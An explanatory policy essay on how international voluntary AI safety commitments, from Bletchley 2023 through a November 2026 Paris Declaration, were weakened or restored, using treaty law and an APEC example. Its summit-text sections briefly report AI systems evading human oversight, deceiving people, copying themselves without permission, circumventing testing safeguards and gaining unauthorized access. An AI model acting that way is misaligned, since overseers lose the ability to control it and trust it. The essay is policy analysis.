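# Keeping international voluntary AI safety commitments from being reopened or diluted at later meetings

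## What a summit commitment is and how it can be weakened

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises, by governments or by companies that develop AI, to limit the technology's risks through steps such as testing a model before release. They create no legal obligation under international law. The best-known international commitments come from a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each summit ends with an outcome document, which is the declaration, statement or set of commitments that the participants issue. Much of the safety language in these documents concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

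Each summit's host starts a new document, so a promise from one summit carries over to the next only if someone writes it in again. Delegates can repeat, strengthen, soften or omit it. Diplomats in trade, arms control and climate policy have faced this problem for decades, partly because of the legal nature of such documents.

### Non-binding texts and treaties

Lawyers usually explain a non-binding agreement by contrast with a treaty. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) takes its definition of a treaty from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 convention that contains the general rules for treaties. A treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. A non-binding agreement is not governed by international law, so a state that ignores it breaks no international legal duty, owes no reparation,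 and gives the other participants no legal ground for countermeasures.

Binding and non-binding agreements can be hard to tell apart. Some governments look at what the parties intended, while others look at the subject matter, text and context, regardless of what the parties say they meant. States sometimes disagree about whether a document is binding. The United States regarded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as non-binding, while Iran insisted that it was binding. Bradley and colleagues also recount that in the 1990s the United States treated certain defence memoranda as binding, while Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom saw them as only political commitments.

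To avoid such quarrels, drafters choose words that show whether they intend a text to be binding. Anthony Aust (2013), in *Engelsk traktat- og MOU-terminologi*, a word list from his handbook on treaty law, pairs treaty terms with their equivalents in a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a common form of non-binding text. "Shall" becomes "will", "agree" becomes "decide", "Parties" become "Participants" and "obligations" become "commitments". The *Guidance Note* from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT) also pairs "shall" with "will". "Will" is about as strong as a verb in such a text gets. On Aust's list, "commitment" is the term a drafter picks to avoid creating an obligation, even though it sounds solemn in a summit communiqué.

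A company's pledge is one step further from treaty law. Bradley and colleagues define even a non-binding international agreement as one between states, or between a state and an international organisation. When an AI developer signs a list of promises at a summit, it is making a public statement of company policy with governments as witnesses. (National consumer or securities law may still attach consequences to a false statement, but that is a separate matter.)

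These texts still have some value. International law itself relies heavily on coordination, reciprocity and reputation, as Bradley and colleagues point out, and those pressures also act on non-binding promises. The British prime minister Harold Wilson called the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a major East–West accord of the Cold War, a "moral commitment" rather than a treaty, but *Legal and Non-Legal Norms* (2009) finds some sort of obligation on the participating states in the Act's wording and history. Treaties still have an advantage. Hathaway notes in *Nonbinding International Agreements* that breaking a treaty may damage a state's reputation and bring reciprocal penalties even where nobody expects direct legal enforcement.

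How long a non-binding text lasts depends on the people in office. Robert Lansing, the US secretary of state, acknowledged that his 1917 understanding with Japan over China declared American policy for as long as the president and the State Department wanted to continue it. But such an arrangement can outlast the officials who made it. William Howard Taft, as secretary of war, described an agreement on jurisdiction in the cities at either end of the Panama Canal as "revocable at will", and later administrations still observed it.

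### Why the treaty rules give no protection

The Vienna Convention makes a treaty fairly hard to weaken. Aust, in *Modern Treaty Law and Practice*, treats the Convention's amendment rules as residual, meaning they apply only where a treaty does not provide otherwise. Under these rules, a state that wants to change a multilateral treaty for everyone must notify all the contracting states, and each has the right to take part in the decision and the negotiation. An amendment does not bind a party that refuses it, and the old text continues to govern that party's relations with the rest. A treaty can be ended only under its own terms or with the consent of all parties, except on exceptional grounds such as another party's serious breach. If the treaty does not mention withdrawal, a state can leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and must give twelve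 months' notice.

A summit declaration lacks the safeguards of a treaty, because the law of treaties does not apply to it. The next host does not have to notify earlier participants of a change, or even invite them to the meeting. A government can leave without notice by never mentioning the text again. No rule determines which of two inconsistent declarations prevails.

A later, weaker declaration that has no legal force cannot legally repeal the earlier one. A government that prefers the older wording can keep following it and remind others that they once accepted it, but cannot hold them legally accountable for departing from it.

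### How negotiators produce an outcome document

Practice varies between forums, but the host's officials usually start by circulating a first draft, often called the zero draft, weeks or months before the meeting. The host may consult allies, experts or companies beforehand, but it alone decides what this draft contains. That gives it a good deal of power. If the host carries over a sentence from the previous year, the sentence stays unless somebody objects. If the host leaves it out, another participant has to propose restoring it, and the others have to be willing to accept it.

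Invited delegations then send in amendments, and the host compiles them. Disputed words go into square brackets, sometimes with the name of the delegation that wants them. Suppose that the draft contains the sentence "Developers will test frontier models before release and publish the results." After a round of comments it might read:

> Developers [will] [should] test frontier models before release [and publish the results].

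Officials go through the text line by line, trying to remove the brackets. Any delegation can propose new wording, even for a paragraph that had no brackets. Companies and civil society groups usually have to persuade the host or a friendly delegation to propose wording for them. Agreement on a paragraph is often provisional, because delegates may still need approval from their capitals and many negotiations treat nothing as agreed until everything is. A delegation that loses on paragraph 12 may therefore try to reopen paragraph 4.

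The most disputed bracketed passages go to senior officials or ministers, usually with a compromise proposed by the host. Any participant can still formally ask for changes, but in practice a late amendment threatens the whole package, so only a delegation willing to risk that has much leverage. If participants adopt the text by consensus, one objection can hold it up. Sometimes the host instead opens a finished text for endorsement, and each state or company decides whether to add its name. Those who arrive late can then no longer negotiate the wording. They can sign, decline to sign, or sign and issue a statement explaining how they interpret the text.

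### Reopening, dilution and updating

Reopening means putting the wording or substance of an agreed text back up for negotiation. Dilution means any change that makes a commitment require less, cover less or apply to fewer parties. The two often occur together, but negotiators can also reopen a paragraph to strengthen it. They can dilute a commitment without changing the old text by adopting a new one that omits it.

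Legitimate updating is harder to define. A workable first check is whether a developer that did only what the new text requires would also keep the old promise. If so, the new text is at least as demanding. If the developer could still break the old promise, part of that promise has been dropped or weakened. The number of signatories needs a separate check, since a demanding text with half as many may achieve less than its predecessor.

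The check gives false alarms when technical details change. If a commitment names a particular test, and within two years every new model passes it easily, replacing it with a harder test is an update, even though a developer could then comply without running the old one. Keeping the old wording would weaken the commitment, since it would require less and less in practice. In such cases one has to ask what the provision was for and whether the new version serves that purpose as well as the old one did. Negotiators can disagree about this in good faith, but a delegation that wants a weaker text also has an incentive to call its proposal an update.

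### Six routes of dilution

The invented sentence about testing can lose force in at least six ways.

| Route | Wording afterwards | What the change allows |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Developers will test frontier models before release." | A developer keeps its results private. |
| Weaker verb | "We encourage developers to test frontier models before release and publish the results." | A developer does neither, having promised neither. |
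| Added qualifier | "Developers will test frontier models before release and, where appropriate, publish the results." | A developer decides that publication is not appropriate. |
| Narrower or vaguer scope | "Developers will test frontier models for cyber risks before release and publish the results." | Biological and other risks go untested. |
| Fewer signatories | "Developers will test frontier models before release and publish the results." Eleven companies sign; twenty signed the previous text. | Nine companies drop the promise. |
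| Reinterpretation or renaming | "Developers will test frontier models before release and publish the results." A later note adds: "A summary on request counts as publication." | A developer withholds its report and still claims to comply. |

A later document can also omit the whole sentence, and a reader who has only that document will see no sign that anything is missing. Comparing the two texts will show a changed verb or an added qualifier. The last two routes leave the sentence identical, so readers have to check the list of names, the title, and what governments and companies say about the text afterwards.

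Vague wording can weaken a commitment while appearing to expand it. "Developers will evaluate advanced AI systems and share relevant information" seems to cover more systems than the original, but it sets no deadline before release and doesn't define "advanced" or "relevant." A developer could comply by describing an evaluation to a business partner a year after launch.

These ways of weakening a commitment can also be combined. A few small edits could turn the original sentence into "We encourage interested developers to evaluate advanced AI systems, as appropriate" without any delegation proposing to give up pre-release testing. Some of those edits may have been useful, because a qualifier can bring in a state or company that would otherwise refuse to sign. Whether the weaker wording was worth it depends on what the new signatory does, which can't be judged from the text alone.

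### A case of omission: APEC and the World Trade Organization

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) has 21 member economies, including the United States, China, Japan and Russia. Its leaders meet every year under a different host and normally agree by consensus on a joint declaration that has no legal force. Its recent declarations are therefore easy to compare from one year to the next.

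In November 2024, the Machu Picchu Declaration (APEC, 2024) reaffirmed support for "the rules-based multilateral trading system, with the WTO at its core". The leaders also promised to work toward reform of the World Trade Organization (WTO) and to speed up full implementation of its Trade Facilitation Agreement, and they recalled a commitment on its dispute settlement system. A year later, the Gyeongju Declaration (APEC, 2025) did not mention the WTO or use the word "multilateral". It reaffirmed that trade and investment are vital to the region's prosperity, and noted "various discussions on the current state and future of global trade".

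In May 2025 the trade ministers' statement from APEC (2025) still listed "Connectivity through Multilateral Trading System" among the year's priorities, and The Vibes' *APEC ministers stress WTO's role amid trade uncertainty* quotes the ministers calling WTO rules "an integral part of the global trading system". In October, however, Jiji Press' *APEC Ministers Wrap Up Talks without Joint Statement* (2025) reported that foreign and trade ministers had ended their meeting on the 30th without a joint statement because they disagreed on free trade and the management of AI, and had left officials to continue the talks. Financial News' *‘Gyeongju Declaration’ Omits Multilateral Free Trade Language* (2025) reported that the South Korean president, Lee Jae-myung, later said negotiators had completed the leaders' declaration only on the morning of its announcement.

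The same newspaper, citing diplomatic sources, describes the result as a compromise in which the WTO went into the ministers' text instead. APEC's *Joint Ministerial Statement* (2025) recognises the organisation's importance and calls its rules "key to facilitating global trade". It also keeps the promise on the Trade Facilitation Agreement almost intact. The leaders commended the outcomes of the ministerial meeting without naming any of them. So "dropped" is accurate for the leaders' declaration but a little too strong for APEC as a whole. The reference to the WTO moved from the leaders' declaration to the lower-level ministerial statement, which omits the phrases "reaffirm our support" and "at its core".

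Asia Business Daily's *Significance of Presenting a Comprehensive Direction for Cooperation on Global Economic Issues* reports that the Trump administration opposed the WTO references. Heo Yoon, a professor of international trade quoted in the newspaper Dawn, thought the other members were also conceding, to some degree, that the old trade order would be hard to restore, and both explanations can be true. The United States had joined the 2024 consensus under President Biden, and the change fits Lansing's description of a policy that lasts as long as the government wants it fairly well.

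The same two declarations give a clear example of a weakened verb. In 2024 the leaders wrote "We reiterate our efforts to triple renewable energy capacity globally". In 2025 they wrote "We note discussions on renewable energy and energy intensity", which keeps the topic but drops the effort and the target. Their 2024 commitment to phase out inefficient fossil fuel subsidies does not appear in the 2025 text. These changes drew less press attention than the WTO did.

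*(Update) APEC Leaders Omit WTO Role in Declaration for 2nd Straight Year* (2026) reports that the leaders who met in Shenzhen in November 2026 again left out the WTO's role. The trade paragraphs of APEC (2026) mention supply chains and "regional economic cooperation". The document was also titled "Outlook" instead of "Declaration". An unnamed source told Sada El-Balad's *قادة «أبك» يعتمدون «رؤية شنتشن 2026» بدلا من إعلانهم المشترك المعتاد* (2026) that China, as host, had chosen the word, but gave no motive. The new name may matter little, since APEC (2026) is filed on APEC's website as a "Leaders' Declaration". The second omission probably matters more. Negotiators like to reuse agreed language, wording that the same parties accepted before, because it spares them a fresh dispute. Any delegation that wants the WTO sentence back when Viet Nam hosts in 2027 will have to take it from a text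 older than the last two leaders' texts.

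## How the AI summit texts changed between 2023 and 2026

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union declared that the most capable AI models might cause catastrophic harm. In New Delhi in February 2026, 26 of those 28 countries endorsed a summit declaration that does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Later that year, two smaller groups of governments took up the subject again, without the United States or China.

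The texts consist largely of general goodwill, so it helps to track four specifics: whether governments acknowledged severe or catastrophic risk, whether anyone promised to test models before releasing them, whether the texts included thresholds of risk or model ability at which somebody has to act, and whether they cited earlier summits.

### Seven texts and their signatories

| Text | Date | Signatories | US | China | UK |
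|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris statement | 10–11 February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union (early count) | No | Yes | No |
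| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission (at launch) | No | No | No |
| Paris Declaration on AI safety and security | 9 November 2026 | 9 states and 9 companies (Dutch copy) | No | No | Yes |

The list of countries in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) grew by one in October 2024, when New Zealand joined. The Seoul summit produced a declaration by leaders, with a short annex on safety science, and a longer statement by ministers. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three texts. The ministers' statement does not list Brazil, China or Ireland, which were on the Bletchley list.

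Totals for the later texts depend on when they were counted, because governments could add their names afterwards. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsers, while India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 names, including the Finnish president and prime minister. A day after the launch, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported 21 countries and the European Commission.

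The United States, China and the United Kingdom all signed only two of the seven texts, Bletchley and New Delhi.

### Severe and catastrophic risk

The participants at Bletchley agreed that frontier models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and mentioned problems of control as well as misuse.

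The leaders who met in Seoul six months later wrote only of "the broad range of risks", and they put safety beside innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". The next day, their ministers were more specific. They replaced the earlier word "catastrophic" with "severe", but they described what a severe risk would look like. A model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The change of adjective did not dilute the text, because an evaluator can test for the abilities the ministers listed but not for "catastrophic" harm in general.

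The Paris statement of February 2025 contains much less about safety. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is the version that EU governments received three days before the summit, and its safety paragraph is unchanged in the final text. The word "safe" appears in lists of adjectives, between "ethical" and "secure". The only risks participants promised to keep addressing were those "to information integrity". Most of the rest is about digital divides, energy and jobs.

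One sentence in the 2026 New Delhi text resembles a sentence in the 2023 Bletchley text. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks", and of actions to address them, was "especially urgent". At New Delhi, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". Whether or not the drafters worked from the older text, the later wording is weaker. Governments noted the point rather than affirming it, called the work "important" rather than "especially urgent", referred to "security aspects" rather than "risks", and left out actions to address them.

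The Call for Control, which the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched in September 2026, brought the subject back. The Bletchley Declaration had addressed potential harm, while the leaders behind the Call wrote that AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They called the risks "serious" and did not use the word "catastrophic".

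### Testing before release

None of the summit texts endorsed by states, from Bletchley to New Delhi, contains a promise to test models before release. The Bletchley participants affirmed that frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing and evaluations, but did not say when these should happen, so a developer could test a model a month after launch and still be consistent with the wording.

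As chair, Britain put more into documents it issued itself. These included the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) and a chair's statement on safety testing. The statement covered tests before and after deployment, and the Seoul leaders later "acknowledged" it in their annex. A host can write more in its own name than it can persuade 28 delegations to accept, but a chair's statement is weaker evidence of what those delegations promised.

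The Seoul ministers added outside evaluators to the text, recognising their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models that could pose severe risks. They also planned to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing, but again did not specify when testing should happen. Participants at the 2025 Paris summit made no promise about testing. The nearest equivalent in New Delhi was the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks that anyone may adapt.

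The Call for Control is the first of these texts to include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". The leaders also asked that evaluators get enough access to assess the risks. However, they called for companies to develop the safety protocols that include mandatory testing, so each company would write the mandate into its own rules, and that sentence doesn't commit any government to imposing it. No company signed the Call, so it is a demand on developers rather than a promise by them.

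### Risk thresholds

The summit texts grew stronger and then weaker, most visibly on thresholds. At Bletchley, governments said only that they might, "where appropriate", classify risks according to national circumstances.

In Seoul the ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without mitigation. They also planned to define the model capabilities that could produce such a risk. Unusually for these texts, they set a target date, with the ambition of "developing proposals for consideration in advance of the AI Action Summit", due in Paris nine months later.

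The Paris statement doesn't include the threshold proposals that ministers had planned at Seoul, explain their absence or set a new date for them. No delegation had to reopen the Seoul wording, because a new document under a new host could simply leave the task out. This broke no firm promise, since the ministers had only written "plan" and "ambition". The New Delhi text doesn't mention thresholds either.

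Thresholds came up again in the Call for Control, whose signatories wanted UN member states to explore an institution able to "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This assumes that someone has already set the thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the Call does not specify any, and that it creates neither an agency nor a testing regime. More than two years after Seoul, the work that the ministers had scheduled for early 2025 had still not been done at the international level.

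### References to earlier summits

The Seoul leaders wrote that they were "building on the work" of Bletchley, and their ministers acknowledged what it had started. In Paris the participants commended both earlier summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". On this point the Paris wording was no weaker than Seoul's. The Seoul leaders had also only "noted" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at their summit, and leaders can note commitments without supporting them.

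The New Delhi text breaks with the earlier ones by naming none of the previous summits, referring instead to "existing international and other initiatives". The Call for Control also leaves them out and welcomes "recently launched initiatives" instead.

The later texts also stopped mentioning the next summit. The Bletchley text ends with a plan to meet again in 2024, and the Seoul leaders' text looks ahead to the summit in France. The Paris statement lists coming events, including a summit in Kigali and a conference in China, but leaves out the next summit in the series, even though its host, India, co-chaired the Paris meeting. The New Delhi text doesn't name a next meeting.

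### Why the United States and Britain stayed out in 2025 and signed in 2026

Business Standard (2025) reported that 58 countries, the EU and the African Union had signed the declaration in Paris, and that the United States and the United Kingdom had refused. J. D. Vance, the US vice-president, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, whereas a British government spokesperson said that the declaration offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

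By the time the leaders arrived, there was little room to accommodate objections. The Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that EU member states had approved the statement on the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. One sentence, on mapping existing areas of AI governance, changed after that, but a government with a serious objection could in practice only sign the text or decline to.

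A year later both governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Unlike the Paris statement, it does not mention the UN's planned dialogue on AI governance, or use the word "governance" at all. It does refer to "respecting national sovereignty" and, though short, uses the word "voluntary" ten times. On security, the endorsers recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation".

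The American government could accept this wording without changing what it did, and so could the EU, whose AI legislation fits under "appropriate policy frameworks". The phrase about industry does not specify measures, companies or a standard, so it might cover the Seoul company commitments or a developer's blog post. *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps*, in Daily Sabah, reports that analysts had expected this outcome, given the summit's broad focus and the vague promises of earlier ones. The softer wording probably made it possible for the United States to sign, although the wording and the American position could have changed for separate reasons.

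The New Delhi summit had almost no influence on the wording of its declaration. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft dated 10 February, more than a week before the leaders met. It matches the text they adopted except for spelling and grammar corrections and the list of endorsers. Anyone who wanted the word "risk" in the declaration therefore had to get it into the draft before 10 February.

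### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, convened a remote meeting of governments and companies. The resulting text is called a "Paris Call" in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and a declaration in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

The official copies also differ in substance. The Dutch copy lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists ten companies, adding Sakana AI, and four civil society signatories. In the Dutch copy, the participants see an urgent need for results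 in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian copy omits "verification". A notice on Canada's page says the statement is still open and "being updated", which may explain the different lists but is a less convincing explanation for the missing word. Participants at a later meeting who want to reaffirm the declaration will first have to agree on which version they mean.

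The signatories came closer to Seoul's description of the danger than anyone had since 2024. They wrote of dangerous misuse, including cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". They did not use the words "severe" or "catastrophic".

The developers also committed to build in "fail-safe mechanisms" for stopping any model they control, even one that is still in training or that only their own staff use. None of the earlier state texts contains this promise. It matters because a rule about release does not cover a model that causes trouble inside the company building it. Governments committed to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format.

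The promise on testing is weaker. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The text does not mention evaluation before deployment. A developer that judges an outside evaluation inappropriate, or has no existing arrangement for one, can release its model and still claim to comply. Seven weeks earlier, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had all signed the Call for Control, which included mandatory pre-deployment testing.

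In exchange, those governments gained the signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, whereas no company had signed the Call. A qualified promise from developers may be worth more than an unqualified demand from people who do not build models. The signatories also made a firmer-sounding commitment to ensure "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", with independent evaluation, but it has force only where "competent national authorities" have established or recognised such standards. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

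The declaration cites the Seoul company commitments by name as one of several efforts that "laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation". The others are the G7's Hiroshima process and Evian meeting, a UN Security Council meeting on AI, and the Call for Control. The list omits the Bletchley and New Delhi summits and France's own 2025 summit.

Calling earlier commitments groundwork does not reaffirm them. The declaration opens with "We reaffirm", but that sentence reaffirms a "shared interest and common responsibility" rather than any earlier commitment. In Seoul, the companies had promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model that they could not keep below them. The November text does not contain the word "threshold" or any equivalent wording. Its shutdown clause requires a developer to be able to stop a model, but does not set a level of risk at which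 the developer must stop it.

The United States and China did not sign, nor did South Korea or India, which had both hosted earlier summits. Fifteen of the 20 countries behind the Call for Control, including Germany, Australia and Singapore, are not on the Dutch list. Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI, which all signed the Seoul commitments, are not on it either, and neither is any Chinese developer. Some of the missing countries and companies may still join.

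*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks means of enforcement. The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions, which supports the complaint, but none of the earlier texts include sanctions either.

### Dilution, or a division of labour?

One reading of this history is that governments diluted the safety language between 2024 and early 2026, and that a smaller group then restored part of it. The lists of endorsing countries support this reading. All the Bletchley countries except Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which does not mention risk, so newcomers alone do not account for the omission. What happened to the Seoul thresholds also supports this reading.

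This reading can make Bletchley look stronger than it was. The 2023 declaration used memorable words about harm but set no thresholds and did not promise tests before release. The most demanding state text of the first four summits was the Seoul Ministerial Statement, but China never signed it, and much of its substance is expressed with verbs like "plan" and "recognize". The later texts dropped a shared description of the danger and a piece of scheduled work, but governments had never accepted a set of firm duties that could be dropped.

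The other reading is that the summits took on a wider agenda while safety work moved to other bodies. A meeting of 90 countries will have different priorities from a meeting of 28, and many governments care more about access to computing power than about the behaviour of models they will never build. Meanwhile, a network of national AI safety institutes works on evaluation methods, and WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) mentions a brief on loss of human control from the UN's new scientific panel on AI. Three days after the Paris Declaration, Britain and Norway agreed in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to explore closer cooperation between their AI institutes, including on testing.

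These bodies study risks and exchange methods, which is roughly what the Bletchley countries intended when they resolved to support a scientific network. "Moved" describes that part of the agenda fairly but fits the promises much less well. A scientific panel cannot commit a developer to anything, and the British and Norwegian ministers stated that their text creates no rights or obligations. Thresholds survived in companies' own policies, but the Call for Control is good evidence that no international body had taken them over, since its signatories would be unlikely to have proposed to "explore creating" an institution for the purpose if one already existed.

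A summit text that omits a subject can still refer readers to work on it elsewhere. When APEC's leaders dropped the World Trade Organization from their statement in 2025, their ministers' statement included the reference, and the leaders at least commended the ministers' work. The Paris participants of 2025 similarly commended Bletchley and Seoul. The New Delhi declaration contained no such reference, so a reader could not learn from it that safety work was going on elsewhere, or that 26 of the endorsing countries had declared at Bletchley that the harm might be catastrophic. Dilution is therefore the better explanation for the changes to thresholds and the description of risk. The restoration in November 2026 covered the description of risk but not thresholds.

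### The next meetings

The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, meet in Miami in December 2026. The United States holds the presidency and chose deregulation, energy supply and new technology as its themes, which could include AI but don't obviously include AI safety. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants AI to be a main topic of the discussions and has offered the expertise of the British AI Security Institute, according to Libnanews.

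The summit series continues in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Switzerland signed the Bletchley Declaration, joined the ministers' statement in Seoul and endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, but was not among the first signatories of the Call for Control and is not on either published list for the Paris Declaration. As host, it will have to decide which of these texts to draw on. The New Delhi wording is the most recent that the United States and China have both accepted, and reusing it would be the easiest way to keep both countries' support. A delegation that wants wording on severe risk that both have accepted would have to go back to the Bletchley Declaration, which will be more than three and a half years old by then.

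## Defining what a text covers

Anyone who accuses a government or company of weakening a promise first has to show what the promise covered. Suppose a text contains only the sentence "Developers will test advanced models." A company can reply that its model isn't advanced, that the real developer is the supplier it bought the model from, or that the promise never applied to models it keeps for its own staff. None of these arguments requires reopening the text. Drafters can rule out most of them by specifying who has to act, on which systems, by when and with what exceptions, though each detail may give some delegation a reason not to sign.

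### Ways of fixing the scope

Small differences in a definition can change which models it covers. At Bletchley, governments described frontier AI partly as models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models". Read literally, "today" is November 2023, so the description covers every later model that is at least as capable as the best models of that date, including many that are no longer near the frontier. The companies at Seoul used a similar definition without "today's", so a model can drop out of scope when competitors overtake it, even if it is as useful to an attacker as before.

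A text also needs to name the person or body that has to act. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024) recognises the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI, but does not name the organisations or list what they have to do. Its annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), says "We intend to coordinate our efforts". This identifies the actors, but a collective "we", unlike "each participant will", lets each government leave the work to the others.

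Negotiators can exclude part of a subject from a text to protect the commitments on the rest. The UN General Assembly's March 2024 resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which the Seoul leaders welcomed, applies only to systems "in the non-military domain". A defence ministry has little reason to oppose a text that doesn't cover its systems, and a written exception makes it harder to claim later that a wider one was understood. The limit in the Seoul annex is less explicit. The leaders commended institutes that work on the safety of "commercially and publicly available AI systems", which leaves out military systems and probably also models that a developer uses only in-house. It isn't clear whether they meant to leave out in-house models, a gap that the shutdown clause in the Paris Declaration of November 2026 avoids.

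A deadline lets others tell when a promise is overdue. The companies at Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France, so anyone could check in February 2025 which of them had. The ministers stated only an "ambition" to have threshold proposals ready by the same date, which made that date easier to miss.

Drafters use a "without prejudice" clause to leave a disputed matter as it stands. The best-known example is Article IV of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty. Seven of the twelve original signatories claimed territory in Antarctica, and others recognised no claims. They agreed that nothing in the treaty would count as giving up, supporting or denying a claim, which let them ban military bases without first settling who owned the land. Rival governments could similarly agree to report AI incidents "without prejudice to" their positions on export controls. Such a clause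 can also protect earlier commitments by stating that a new, shorter text does not change them. It has to name something narrow, however, because a commitment "without prejudice to national security" lets each government exempt almost anything.

If none of this settles a dispute, the host can move the contested item into an annex, which may be easier to revise, or into a separate document with its own signatories.

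### Obligation, precision and delegation

A non-binding text can contain all these details. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), by the international relations scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, helps explain why by comparing agreements along three separate dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how far the parties give someone else authority to interpret the rule, apply it or settle disputes about it.

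A commitment's precision and its legal force vary independently. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty legally binds its parties to act with "due regard" for one another's interests, but it is hard to say what would breach that duty. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is not a treaty, yet its participants promised to give at least 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, and to state the size of the forces. For a state whose territory extended beyond Europe, such as the Soviet Union, the promise covered only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its frontiers with other European participants.

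In 1981 the Soviet Union announced its Zapad-81 exercise but left out some of the details that the Final Act required. It had not asked to reopen the Act, but other governments could check its notice against the list of required details. President Ronald Reagan cited the omission as a violation of a political commitment in a report to Congress in January 1984. Two years later, in Stockholm, the participants lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops and lengthened the notice from 21 days to 42. The numbers made it obvious that the promise had become stronger, and a cut to 14 days would have been just as obvious. If the original promise had been "timely notice of significant manoeuvres", a government could have given less and less notice for years without a clear breach.

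Precise wording makes the weakening of a commitment visible but doesn't prevent it. The Soviet Union could tolerate the criticism, and any participant could hold a manoeuvre with 24,000 troops without notifying anyone.

Most AI summit texts are low on all three dimensions. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 contains a little delegation because it relies on standards from national authorities. The companies at Seoul made the most precise promises, probably in part because they had their own document.

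### Four documents at Seoul

The Seoul summit produced four documents, counting the annex and the company commitments. The same governments endorsed the leaders' declaration and its annex on safety science, so the annex gave the subject its own text without changing the signatories. More countries endorsed the ministers' statement. Sixteen companies had joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the launch, and the total later reached 20.

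The arrangement mainly protected the company commitments. Developers could accept thresholds and a publication date without waiting for 27 governments to agree on either, and no government had to vouch for them. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, signed even though its government joined none of the state texts. The annex, which covers research methods and a proposed network of institutes, gained some protection too. A government that later dislikes the declaration's language on governance or digital divides can still take part in the network.

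The drawback was that the documents were only loosely connected. The leaders welcomed the annex but did not mention the ministers' statement, which had yet to appear. They also referred to the company commitments without assigning any government to check whether the companies kept them. Later drafters could also cite some of the documents and omit others. The Paris Declaration, for example, cited the company commitments but not the ministers' statement. If Seoul had produced a single text, the declaration could not have cited one without the other.

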